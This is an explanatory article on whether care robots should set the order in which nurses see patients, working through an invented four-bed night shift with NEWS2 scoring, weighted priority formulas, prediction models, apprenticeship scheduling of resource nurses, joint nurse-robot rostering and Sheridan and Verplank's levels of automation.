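# Should care robots decide which patient a nurse sees first?

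## How nurses put patients in order, and what care robots do now

Prioritisation in nursing means deciding the order in which patients or care tasks get attention when a nurse cannot attend to them all at once. Hospital nurses do this all day, because each usually looks after several patients who need medicines, observations, washing, meals and answers to questions, and much of this is due at the same time. For most of the profession's history, nurses have worked out the order in their heads, with some help from paper charts and each other. Software now proposes part of the order. Programs sort arriving patients by urgency, calculate risk scores from vital signs and draw up rosters. On one labour ward, researchers had a robot suggest to the nurse in charge which nurse should look after which patient.

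An assistive care robot is a physical robot that supports care by carrying, lifting, monitoring, informing or keeping people company. Whether such a robot should decide which patient a nurse sees first involves two questions. The first is whether it should set the priority rule, meaning the criteria and weights that put patients in order. The second is whether it should make the individual ordering decision, meaning which patient the nurse goes to now. A hospital committee can write a priority rule months in advance, but someone on the ward has to make each ordering decision on the spot. Someone could consider a robot fit for one of these jobs but not the other.

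### Four beds at night

In an invented case, four patients on a hospital ward need something at ten past three. One registered nurse is on duty with one robot, which can fetch supplies, watch the rooms through cameras, talk to patients and show a suggested order of visits on its screen.

The man in bed 3 had bowel surgery yesterday, and his early warning score, a number that summarises his vital signs, has just gone from 2 to 5. The woman in bed 7 has dementia and is climbing out of bed. The patient in bed 9 should have had an intravenous antibiotic at two o'clock. The man in bed 12 has nearly normal readings, but he looks wrong to the nurse. He is a bit grey, and he was chatty at midnight but isn't now. She couldn't tell a doctor much more than that.

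Many nurses would probably go to the patient in bed 7 first, because she may fall within seconds and sitting her down again may take only a minute. So the order depends on how soon harm would come and how long the remedy takes, as well as on how ill each patient is. The next choice is harder, and reasonable nurses could disagree about beds 3 and 12.

### Five decisions that share a name

People in hospitals use the word "prioritising" for at least five decisions, which differ in who makes them and how long they last.

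In triage, a nurse sorts arriving patients into urgency classes that set how soon each is seen, usually after a few minutes with someone she has never met. The Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in American emergency departments, is a short series of questions. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, which means level 1. She then asks whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused, drowsy, or in severe pain or distress, any of which means level 2. For everyone else, she estimates how many different kinds of resource the department will need, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids (five blood tests still count as one kind). None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3, unless the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen saturation is bad enough for her to consider level 2. The top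 two levels are therefore based on danger, and the bottom three mostly on expected workload. Undertriage is rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, and overtriage is rating a patient as more urgent.

The nurse with the four beds is ordering tasks during a shift. She already knows her patients, the quality of her information about them varies widely, and she may have to change the order as soon as the next call bell rings.

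The resource nurse, also called the charge nurse, assigns nurses to patients as part of distributing staff, beds and patients across a unit. This is a form of scheduling that normally holds for a whole shift. It also determines in advance which patients will compete for the same nurse's time. If beds 3 and 12 had been assigned to different nurses, much of the conflict at ten past three would not exist.

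Escalation means calling for help when a patient deteriorates. A nurse who calls a doctor for the patient in bed 3 may still go to the patient in bed 7 while the doctor is on the way.

When nurses run out of time on a shift, the care that was last on the list is done late or not at all, often without anyone experiencing this as a decision.

### Reordering work in the middle of it

Researchers who have followed nurses through their shifts call the mental work behind task ordering "stacking". The nurse keeps a mental list of what to do, for whom and how, and rearranges it with every new observation. Many of the factors she considers have little to do with disease, such as who else is on duty, which colleague is struggling, whether the pump on the trolley works, and what has to be finished before something else can start. She can give a painkiller ahead of other tasks because the physiotherapist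 is coming in twenty minutes and the session will be useless without it.

The list changes often, though how often depends on which interruptions are counted. *How much time do nurses have for patients?* reports about two interruptions an hour from observations on two wards of one hospital, where nurses changed tasks increasingly rapidly and spent around 37% of their time with patients. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* reports 14 an hour, but only during record-keeping. Nurses rank record-keeping below patients' requests and medical orders, so nearly anything can interrupt it. When interrupted, they mostly switched tasks instead of trying to do both at once.

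Iwamoto, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Factors Influencing Nursing Task Prioritization for Supportive Information System Design*, interviewed ten nurses at a Japanese university hospital to find out what information a computer would need to help them prioritize tasks. They sorted the answers into three groups. The first is medical and includes new arrhythmias, drops in blood pressure or oxygen saturation, recent surgery, drains and infusions. The second concerns the patient as a person. One experienced nurse goes to patients with dementia early because waiting makes them anxious and irritable. A novice gives priority to patients who cannot speak, in case something urgent happens to them. Another nurse tries not to keep people waiting when they want to go to the shop or the post office, because waiting harms the relationship. The third group is organisational and includes tablets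 due at nine, glucose measurements before meals, a surgeon who is only free at eleven, and hospital visiting hours.

Iwamoto and colleagues judge the medical factors relatively easy to put into numbers and the other two groups much harder, which matters for any machine that ranks patients. However, the study is small and did not measure how much weight each factor carries. All four experienced nurses worked in cardiology and all six novices in thoracic surgery, so any difference between them could just as well be due to the ward as to experience.

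Medical urgency comes first nearly everywhere. In *Task Allocation Under High Workload*, nurses in Chinese tertiary hospitals described dealing first with vital signs, changes in condition and key medicines, and leaving conversations and explanations for later. Iwamoto and colleagues cite an earlier framework that ranks nursing activities in seven levels, with imminent clinical concerns at the top and personal breaks and social talk at the bottom. Activities with high uncertainty come second, ahead of core care and pain relief. The patient in bed 12 therefore ranks high because the nurse doesn't know what is wrong with him.

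### An early warning score, and what it leaves out

Of the five decisions, only escalation has a single national rule in English hospitals. The Royal College of Physicians set out that rule, NEWS2 (the second version of the National Early Warning Score), in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). According to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, the National Health Service in England has required it for all adults in acute hospitals since 2019. The nurse takes six measurements, gives each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and totals the points. The college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), lists the points as follows.

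| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | no | – | yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
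| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, or not fully alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

(A separate oxygen scale applies to some patients with chronic lung disease, whose recommended saturation is only 88–92%.)

The college's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out how staff should respond to each total. At 0, staff repeat the measurements at least every twelve hours. From 1 to 4, they repeat them at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more. A 3 on any single measurement calls for hourly checks and a review by the medical team. At 5 or more, the nurse must inform the medical team immediately and request an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness. At 7 or more, the patient needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with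 critical care skills.

In the invented example, the man in bed 3 breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), has a saturation of 95% (1), a systolic pressure of 108 (1) and a pulse of 98 (1), and is otherwise normal. His total is 5, the threshold for an urgent response, although no single reading is alarming. The man in bed 12 breathes 20 times a minute, with a saturation of 96%, a systolic pressure of 112 and a pulse of 92. He scores 1, but one more breath a minute, one percentage point less oxygen and a pressure two points lower would raise his score to 5. Because the score groups readings into bands, two rather similar patients can get very different totals. The score also leaves out the colour of a patient's face.

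The patient in bed 7 probably scores 0. Confusion adds 3 points only when it is new, and hers is long-standing. NEWS2 doesn't include her risk of falling or the late antibiotic in bed 9 because its purpose is to detect acute deterioration. It also sets a response for each patient separately, against a common standard, and doesn't specify whom to visit first when several patients need something. A nurse or program that sorts a ward by NEWS2 score is therefore adding a rule that NEWS2 doesn't contain.

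The college calls NEWS2 an aid to clinical assessment. It says that any concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review, whatever the score, and recommends that concern "should always override the NEWS" if the professional thinks escalation is necessary. Some hospitals also let senior ward nurses do less than the score requires. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how these nurses may stand down a high alert, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place, because otherwise the on-call doctors could get more alerts than they can handle.

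Nurses have a good reason to override the score in a case like bed 12. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* cites a figure of 59% for the share of deteriorations that come with abnormal vital signs. If that is roughly right, about two in five come without them. The nurse's unease may still be wrong, since some grey, quiet patients are just tired. The score's benefit is also less certain than its universal use suggests, because the evaluation of response thresholds notes only limited evidence that responses triggered by early warning scores improve survival.

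### What falls off the end of the list

The nursing researcher Beatrice Kalisch defined missed nursing care in 2006 as required care that staff delay or omit in whole or in part. *Missed Nursing Care; Prioritizing the Patient's Needs* (Papathanasiou, Tzenetidis and colleagues, 2024), a review of nine earlier reviews, uses her definition. By that definition, care for the patient in bed 9 already counts as missed an hour before anyone makes a decision about it.

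Missed care is common. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* reviews surveys in which 75% of nurses in England and 93% in Germany had left something undone on their last shift. *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* found that only 6.7% of the emergency nurses surveyed in 2022 had completed everything, and that nurses had missed an average of about six of the thirteen activities on the questionnaire.

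Nurses miss some kinds of care much more often than others. *Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings* (Sarpong, Gent and colleagues, 2026) pooled 45 studies with 139,454 nurses. Helping patients to walk was the most frequently missed activity, at 46%, followed by mouth care (36%), emotional support (33%), bathing (31%) and feeding (30%). The exact percentages are not very reliable. They rest on nurses' own reports, and over 99% of the variation between studies reflects real differences between hospitals, populations and questionnaires rather than chance, so a particular ward's figures could be quite different. The overall pattern is more reliable, because earlier research also found that nurses miss basic care more often than technical care such as giving medicines.

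Iwamoto and colleagues list several tendencies, identified in earlier studies, that help explain which tasks nurses put first. Nurses favour care that keeps the body functioning, tasks whose results they can see at once, tasks that are short or predictable, tasks their team values, and tasks that a doctor or manager will check. Walking an unsteady patient down the corridor, for example, takes a long time, its benefits appear days later, and nobody audits it. Together, these tendencies work much like a priority rule that nobody adopted. Some researchers call the same phenomenon "implicit rationing". *Validation of Polish version of the Basel Extent of Rationing* defines "implicit" to mean that no rules exist to guide the choice, so the individual nurse decides which patients go without care.

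Papathanasiou and colleagues report that some emergency nurses put off essential care for patients already in the department because acutely ill ones might arrive. They also cite a finding that patients on units with a lot of missed care had a 51% greater chance of dying. Such units tend to be short of staff, which is dangerous in other ways too, so missed care may explain only part of the difference. Still, anyone comparing a machine's ordering with a nurse's should look at how nurses order patients on short-staffed wards, where some care, such as helping a patient walk, never gets done.

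### What the robots do

Care robots have so far mostly done physical work. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) distinguishes surgical robots from assistive robots, which support people physically or socially, and from service robots, which dispense medicines, disinfect rooms or let someone be present remotely through a screen. *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* (Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues, 2022) counted 133 nursing systems, including both products and research projects. Its search ended in June 2020, so it is useful for understanding the types of robots but is a poor guide to the newest models.

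The robot TUG carries goods around hospitals and has no contact with patients. Yurina lifts and moves patients, and takes commands from a caregiver by voice or touchscreen. Lio, a mobile robot with an arm, hands people objects, helps staff and entertains residents. BUDDY monitors older people at home and reminds them of appointments. Paro, a furry robotic seal, offers something like animal therapy where real animals can't go. Nieto Agraz and colleagues rate most of these machines as highly autonomous, by which they mean that nobody has to steer the machine while it works. TUG, for example, finds its own way along the corridor, but somebody has to give it the job first.

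A hospital may also buy or test such a robot without relying on it. *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) describes a public hospital in Singapore that had tried robots on its general medical wards to deliver supplies and to give patients audio-visual orientation and education on request. When nurses there were interviewed, between October 2023 and June 2024, none of the robots had become part of routine bedside care. The paper also notes that some care settings used socially assistive robots during the COVID-19 pandemic to help screen people for symptoms and exposure, with the aim of reducing contact between people. Of the documented uses, this screening is about the closest to triage.

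None of the cases documented here is a robot in routine use that puts patients in order. The machines that Nieto Agraz and colleagues use to illustrate their categories carry, lift, exercise, remind and comfort, while those in the Singapore pilots made deliveries and gave information. A robot that orders patients may still exist somewhere, particularly as much may have changed since 2020. But the invented robot in the example goes beyond these deployments by showing a list of beds on its screen.

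Care robots can also end up ranking patients through the way they schedule their own chores. Nieto Agraz and colleagues discuss a service robot whose battery is running down when it should be preparing critical medication. It can prepare the medication and then stand idle, or charge first and bring the drug late. It could also pass the choice to a nurse or patient, and the German Ethics Council favours shared decision-making here. A robot with two deliveries to make on one battery is in much the same position. If it takes jobs in the order they came in, that order becomes its priority rule, and one patient's antibiotic may arrive after another patient's clean sheets, even though nobody thought of the robot as ranking patients.

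## How a machine produces an order of patients

To rank patients, a program needs a description of each one in numbers and a priority rule that turns the numbers into an order. The descriptions are similar across programs and consist mostly of vital signs, laboratory results and times. Programs differ more in where the rule comes from. People can write it as a set of weights, or a computer can work it out from what happened to earlier patients or from what experienced nurses did on earlier shifts. According to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, simple tools such as the modified early warning score, a rule written by people and related to NEWS2, remain prevalent in hospitals even though researchers have produced many machine learning methods.

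### A weighted score on the four beds

Suppose a hospital scores each patient in the invented night shift from 0 to 10 on three features: signs of deterioration, waiting (how long something has been overdue) and fall risk. The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and sorts the patients from the highest total to the lowest.

priority = w₁ × deterioration + w₂ × waiting + w₃ × fall risk

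One committee might choose the weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and another 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Bed | Deterioration | Waiting | Fall risk | Total with 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Total with 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

For bed 3, the first total is 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0. With the same patients and readings, the first committee's weights give the order 3, 7, 12, 9, and the second's give 7, 3, 12, 9. If waiting keeps its weight of 0.1 and the other two features share the remaining 0.9, bed 3 comes first whenever deterioration gets more than about 0.58. Measuring the patients cannot show whether that weight should be above or below 0.58, because somebody has to judge how bad a fall is compared with a late response to a failing patient.

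Neither total includes the nurse's worry about bed 12, because worry isn't a feature. The patient in bed 12 ranks just ahead of bed 9, but only because of his fall risk, which isn't what worries her. A hospital could add worry as a fourth feature. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* describes a Dutch score that divides nurses' worry into nine indicators, including circulation, mental state, an unexpected course and the nurse's subjective observations. If the nurse rated her worry at 8 for bed 12 and 0 for the others, he would come first as long as the first committee kept its three weights and gave worry a weight above 0.25. But she would have to stop to enter the rating, and the committee would have one more weight to agree on.

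The program also leaves out the length of each visit, although bed 7's short visit is one reason to go there first. If the program divided each total by the minutes needed, say one for bed 7 and ten for bed 3, bed 7 would come first even with the first committee's weights. But this would also move every quick job up the list and every slow one, such as helping a patient walk, further down.

Even the choice of units can change the order. The antibiotic for bed 9 is seventy minutes late. If a programmer entered waiting time in minutes and kept the weight at 0.1, the delay alone would add 7 points, and bed 9 would probably move from last place to first.

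Real scores contain the same kinds of choice, mostly in their cut-offs. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares the original NEWS with a score for frail older patients that also gives points for pain and agitation. In the geriatric score, the normal band for breathing runs from 12 to 23 breaths a minute, so the man in bed 3, who got two points for 22 breaths, would get none for it. The woman in bed 7, who scores 0 on NEWS2, would get points if the nurse judged her agitated. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* criticises NEWS2 for relying on average "normal" ranges, although what is normal varies between people, and for not showing trends. A patient whose total rose from 2 to 5 in the last hour, like the man in bed 3, gets the same score as one who has had 5 all week.

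### Letting past outcomes set the weights

A prediction model replaces the committee's weights with weights calculated from old records. To build one, a hospital gathers records of thousands of past stays. Each record contains a patient's readings at some moment and a label for what happened next, such as whether the patient had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or died within 24 hours. In the simplest version, called logistic regression, the program computes a weighted sum s much like the one above and converts it into a probability.

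p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The computer then adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. More complex models can also account for combinations of factors, such as a fast pulse mattering more on the day after surgery. On the ward, the program calculates p for every patient and sorts the patients by it.

This removes the argument over 0.7 and 0.4, but someone still has to choose which outcome to predict. If it is transfer to intensive care, bed 7 will probably rank low, because most falls don't lead to a transfer. Bed 9 may rank low too. The hospital could train a second model to predict falls. It would then have, say, a 4% chance of a cardiac arrest in one bed and a 40% chance of a fall in another, and would again need weights to rank the two patients.

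Predicted risk also doesn't measure how much a visit would help. A dying patient receiving only comfort care may have the highest risk on the ward but gain little from an urgent assessment. The training records also include the effects of past care. If nurses have always hurried to a certain kind of patient and so prevented serious harm, the records show good outcomes, and a model fitted to them may rate similar patients as low-risk. If the hospital then sent nurses to other patients first, it would remove the prompt care that had kept the risk low.

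Sepsis alerts, which warn that a patient may be developing a life-threatening response to infection, are a common use of such models. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* says that most predict a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results, then alert the nurse through the electronic record. Many alerts concern patients who clearly aren't at risk, and nurses get tired of them. The alerts also leave the nurse to decide whom to see first. If they appear for beds 3 and 12 at the same time, she knows only that both patients have crossed the threshold.

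Researchers in the United States built a prediction system, CONCERN, that tries to detect nurses' worry from their record-keeping, without asking them to rate it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that nurses write down concerns all over the electronic record, for example in comments beside the vital signs, where colleagues rarely look. On paper charts, they could circle a value in red or put a coloured note at the front. According to the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the model uses patterns in nurses' documentation as signs that they are watching a patient more closely, and predicts deterioration from these patterns.

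This could help in bed 12's case. If the nurse took an extra blood pressure at half past two and typed that he looked grey, his predicted risk might rise even though his readings were close to normal. If she was too busy to do either, the model gets neither signal, and records may well be thinnest on the nights when a ranking would be most useful. There is also a risk of circularity, because once nurses use the score to decide whom to check, their extra checks partly reflect the score and are weaker evidence of independent worry.

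### Copying the resource nurse

The resource nurse on the labour ward of a Boston hospital assigns each patient a room and a nurse and, on a busy day, decides whether to delay a planned caesarean. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, describe a program that suggests room and nurse assignments by imitating resource nurses. They first presented this method, apprenticeship scheduling, in 2016.

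In principle, a solver (a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem) could find the best plan without imitating anyone. The plan must meet a few simple constraints: every patient needs a nurse, no room can hold two patients at once, the stages of labour come in a fixed order, and a nurse whose patient is pushing can't look after anybody else. But the ward has about ten nurses, twenty rooms and twenty patients, and a plan covers twelve hours minute by minute. For the worst case, Gombolay and colleagues calculate more than 2 to the power of a million possibilities, a number with about 300,000 digits. Good solvers rule out most possibilities in bulk, but for a problem this large they still need hints about where to look. Nobody knows in advance, either, how many patients will arrive or how long each labour will last.

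A solver also needs an objective, a formula for judging which of two plans is better, and nobody had one. Gombolay and colleagues state the ward's problem mathematically with nine lines of constraints, but they leave the quantity to minimise as an unspecified function. They cite earlier research in which experts could list the things they consider but had trouble explaining how they weigh them. Asking people directly has had mixed results. The developers of PTIME, an assistant for arranging meetings, used long questionnaires to turn workers' preferences into an objective, but after about a decade of work, users accepted only 60% of its suggestions.

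Apprenticeship scheduling learns from the choices a resource nurse makes. When she takes one action, she shows that she preferred it at that moment to each of the other actions she could have taken. Her choice doesn't show how she would rank those other actions among themselves, so the program only compares the action taken with each action not taken.

The researchers applied the calculation to rooms and nurses, but it is easiest to follow with the four beds. If the night nurse goes to bed 7, the program takes that bed's three features and subtracts the matching features of each bed she passed over.

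- Bed 7 minus bed 3 gives (1, 2, 9) − (5, 1, 2) = (−4, 1, 7).
- Bed 7 minus bed 9 gives (−1, −1, 8).
- Bed 7 minus bed 12 gives (−1, 2, 6).

Each of these differences becomes a training example labeled 1, for "preferred", and the same numbers with their signs reversed become an example labeled 0. One decision among four beds produces six examples. The program adds facts about the whole ward, such as the share of nurses who are free, to each example separately because they would cancel out in a subtraction.

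The computer uses thousands of examples to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the 1s from the 0s. On this ward, the first question might be whether one patient's fall risk exceeds the other's by more than 5. If so, that patient would come first. If not, the patient with more signs of deterioration might come first or, if those are equal, the one who has waited longer.

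To make a recommendation, the program uses the tree to compare every pair of possible actions and picks the action that wins the most comparisons. With the tree just described, bed 7 wins three comparisons, bed 3 two, bed 9 one and bed 12 none. A separately trained tree determines whether to act or wait. After each action, the program repeats the calculation for the new situation.

Missing features do more damage here than in the weighted score. Suppose the nurse leaves bed 7 and goes to bed 12 because the man there looks wrong to her. His features differ from bed 3's by (−3, −1, 1) and from bed 9's by (0, −3, 2), so only his fall risk is higher than theirs. If she often makes such choices, the computer may attribute them to fall risk and start recommending slightly unsteady patients over deteriorating ones.

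In a milder case in Boston, the program sometimes suggested rooms without cardiac monitoring equipment for patients with heart problems. Only one room on the labour ward had the equipment, and the researchers didn't know this until nurses told them, after testing had begun. The method depends on experts naming the relevant features beforehand, as the 2018 paper acknowledges, although Gombolay told MIT News, in *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, that a robot placed on the ward would understand how to coordinate a schedule "just by watching humans doing the different tasks".

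The team observed nurses' decisions in a computer simulation of the ward, which it built with the hospital over about a year. It based patient arrivals and the progress of labour on medical textbooks and papers, then adjusted them. Seven resource nurses played the simulation for two and a half hours in total, which covered sixty simulated hours and yielded more than 3,000 decisions. When a new simulated patient arrived, the trained program could recommend a ward, a bed and a nurse. In an experiment reported in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Hayes and colleagues, 2018), a robot gave such recommendations to nurses and doctors.

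The program copies the nurses' habits, good and bad. Occasional random mistakes do little harm because they differ from one another and largely cancel out. In a test on artificial scheduling problems, the "expert" was a program that chose a task at random 20% of the time, yet fifteen of its schedules were enough for the method to reach at least 90% accuracy, both in choosing tasks and in recognising when to wait. A habit that all seven nurses share doesn't cancel out. If they all tend to give the most demanding patients to the one colleague who never complains, the tree will contain that rule too. A program trained on ordinary ward nurses would probably learn to leave walking and mouth care until last.

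Developers can choose to train a machine only on human decisions that turned out well. Gombolay and colleagues also trained the method on a naval game in which players use decoys to protect a ship from missiles. They used only games in which no missile hit the ship, and the program beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios. They describe no such selection for the labour ward, where it is much harder than in the game to tell afterwards which assignments were good.

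Nurses also differ from one another, but the labour-ward program fits a single tree to all of them. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) criticizes such methods for usually assuming that all experts follow the same rule of thumb, and proposes a model that adapts to each person and then converts into a readable decision tree. If one nurse always puts falls first and another always puts deterioration first, a single tree may combine their choices into a rule that neither would accept. Separate trees avoid this, but the order of patients then depends on whose tree the hospital uses.

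Recorded triage decisions can pass on habits in the same way. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses this effect to study gender bias. The researchers trained a large language model, a program that processes and produces text, to approximate the triage decisions in hospital records so that they could examine the model for bias in those decisions.

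Hospitals are now piloting language models as triage aids, and the models may have biases of their own. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the names and genders in emergency cases to see whether the urgency ratings changed. Changing only the gender tilted DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings in one direction, while Gemini-3-Flash's ratings tilted only when name and gender changed together. DeepSeek's ratings were almost equally accurate for women and men when compared with actual hospital admissions, so a hospital that checked only their accuracy would have missed the bias.

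### Scheduling nurses and robots together

If people write down an objective, a solver can search for the best plan directly. Gombolay and colleagues used a solver this way for the missile game, whose rules supplied the objective. Giving it the imitated plan as a starting point made the search up to 9.5 times faster. In hospitals, researchers have written objectives for robots' errands and for staff rosters, and the details of these formulas strongly affect who waits.

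In *Stochastic scheduling of autonomous mobile robots at hospitals*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) plan the routes of robots that carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. They aim to minimize the hospital's daily cost, which is the sum of a fixed cost per robot, a penalty for each late delivery and the cost of travel time. The penalty is the same for every request and doesn't grow with the delay, so an antibiotic that arrives an hour late costs as much as a vitamin tablet that arrives a minute late. The model also sets the cost of a robot above that of a late delivery, so preventing just one late delivery doesn't justify adding a robot. The formula treats all patients' medicines as equally urgent unless the hospital gives urgent ones a larger penalty.

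*Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi, 2026) presents a more recent model that plans nurses and robots together. A solver assigns nurses to wards and shifts, and schedules when each robot carries supplies, disinfects or charges. The model seeks to reduce both shortage and operating burden. Shortage means required nursing skills and robot errands that the plan leaves uncovered, weighted by ward, shift, skill and type of errand. Operating burden combines uneven workloads, overtime, night shifts, unwelcome assignments, and the robots' energy use and charging. The researchers keep the two objectives separate because few managers could say how much overtime an uncovered hour in intensive care is worth. In their main procedure, the hospital sets a ceiling on shortage and the solver searches for the least burdensome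 plan below it.

The model is careful about how much help a robot provides. A robot earns credit only for an errand it completes, and none at all towards intensive care or other specialised nursing. It also costs nurse time, because someone has to supervise it. For each skill a ward needs, the plan has to satisfy roughly this condition:

qualified nurses − time spent supervising robots + relief from completed errands + shortage ≥ requirement

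If supervising a robot takes a tenth of a nurse's shift, the plan counts her as 0.9 of a nurse for patient care. In a small example with eight nurses and two robots, the solver left a shortage of 0.78, all of it from this deduction.

For their main comparison, the researchers used one artificial test case with twenty nurses, three wards and three robots over a single day. They compared the joint plan with a sequential plan, which fixes the nurses' roster before allocating the robots, and with a plan that uses no robots. The figures measure weighted shortage, so they don't translate into numbers of nurses.

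| Plan | Nursing shortage | Robot-errand shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses only | 39.25 | 20.21 | 59.46 |
| Nurses first, then robots | 37.83 | 20.21 | 58.03 |
| Nurses and robots together | 47.26 | 6.44 | 53.70 |

The joint plan has the lowest total, about 10% below the plan without robots. It also has the largest nursing shortage, about 20% above the plan without robots. The improvement comes entirely from errands, as Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi themselves largely acknowledge. Whether it is an improvement depends on the weight that errands carry. If they counted for less than about 58% of their present weight, the same nurses-only plan would have a lower total than the same joint plan. (With different weights, the solver would of course look for different plans.)

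These totals have other limitations. Each plan only had to keep its shortage below 60, and the solver then seems to have minimised burden, so the nurses-only total of 59.46 may not be the lowest possible. For two of the three plans, the solver stopped within about 5% of a proven optimum. The researchers used no real hospital data and say that their results don't establish clinical benefit.

The model includes each ward's requirements for each shift, but no patients. Its plan can still affect patients, because it determines how many nurses are on a ward when several patients need something at once. In the eight-nurse example, the finished plan puts nurse N3 in intensive care at night while robot R1 charges, but it doesn't specify which patient N3 should see first.

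## When advice becomes a decision

A ranking or a roster affects patients only when people act on it, and hospitals can give those people more or less freedom to disagree with it. The robot's list of beds might appear on its screen as a suggestion, or go to the nurse's phone as the order she has to work in. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for such differences, designed with undersea robots in mind. Researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of automation.

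The table applies it to the invented night shift. The program uses the first committee's weights, so it puts bed 3 first, while the nurse wants to start with bed 7.

| Level | What the machine does | At ten past three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse works out the order herself |
| 2 | Shows all the options | The screen lists the four beds and their readings |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows only beds 3 and 7 |
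| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends bed 3 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It assigns her to bed 3 once she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It assigns her to bed 3 after twenty seconds unless she refuses |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It assigns her to bed 3 and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | It moves bed 9 down the list, which she learns only if she looks it up |
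| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person | It moves bed 9 down and notifies her only if the delay passes a preset limit |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It runs the list and accepts no changes from her |

An alert that the patient in bed 3 has crossed a threshold is at about level 3, because it picks out a patient but leaves the nurse to decide what to do. If it also tells her to go to him now, it is at level 4. In practice, a ranked list of all four beds is also closer to level 4, because the top bed reads as a recommendation, even though the list looks like level 2. A preselected default, such as a visit to bed 3 already ticked on the screen, is at level 5 if nothing happens until she confirms it. An order that stands unless she vetoes it is at level 6.

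A patient order that nobody on the unit can change is harder to place on the scale. It is at least level 7, but levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells people afterwards, and the scale doesn't cover whether they can then undo the decision. A roster on the staffroom wall is completely visible but may still be as final as a decision at level 10. The same software can also be at different levels for different people. If a manager in another city has to approve the roster and the ward can't change it, the software is at level 5 for the manager and level 7 or above for the ward.

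### Authority on paper

A nurse has formal authority over the order in which patients are seen if the hospital's rules let her change it. She has actual control if she can change it in practice, before it affects anyone and with no more trouble than she is willing to accept. A hospital can take away much of that control without changing the rules, and may do so unintentionally.

Advice can become a decision when the nurse has too little time to check it. If the list changes ten times an hour and she needs two minutes to check each new version against what she knows, checking would take up a third of her night. She will probably check a few versions and accept the rest, though on paper she will have approved them all. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, could weaken the checks she does make. A veto at level 6 may be even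 less useful to her, because she can't refuse the visit to bed 3 within twenty seconds if she has both arms round the woman in bed 7.

Nurses on the advice line of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital operator with more than nine million members in California, complain of similar time pressure. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026), seven current and former nurses say managers routinely criticise or question those who spend more than fifteen minutes on a call. One nurse stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man because she had to wait for the police, and she knew the call would raise her average for weeks. Kaiser contradicts the nurses, saying it doesn't use average call time to assess performance. The effect on patients is unknown, because the nurses can't follow what happens after a caller hangs up. A public records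 request in 2024 found no complaints from patients about call times.

Defaults make one choice easier than the other. Agreeing to the ticked visit takes one tap, while disagreeing may take a menu, a password and a typed reason. A default can also become harder to refuse when someone in charge passes it on. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a Nevada hospital's computer system flagged a newly arrived woman for possible sepsis. Because of the flag, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to take the patient to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart therefore received the software's alert as an instruction from the nurse in charge.

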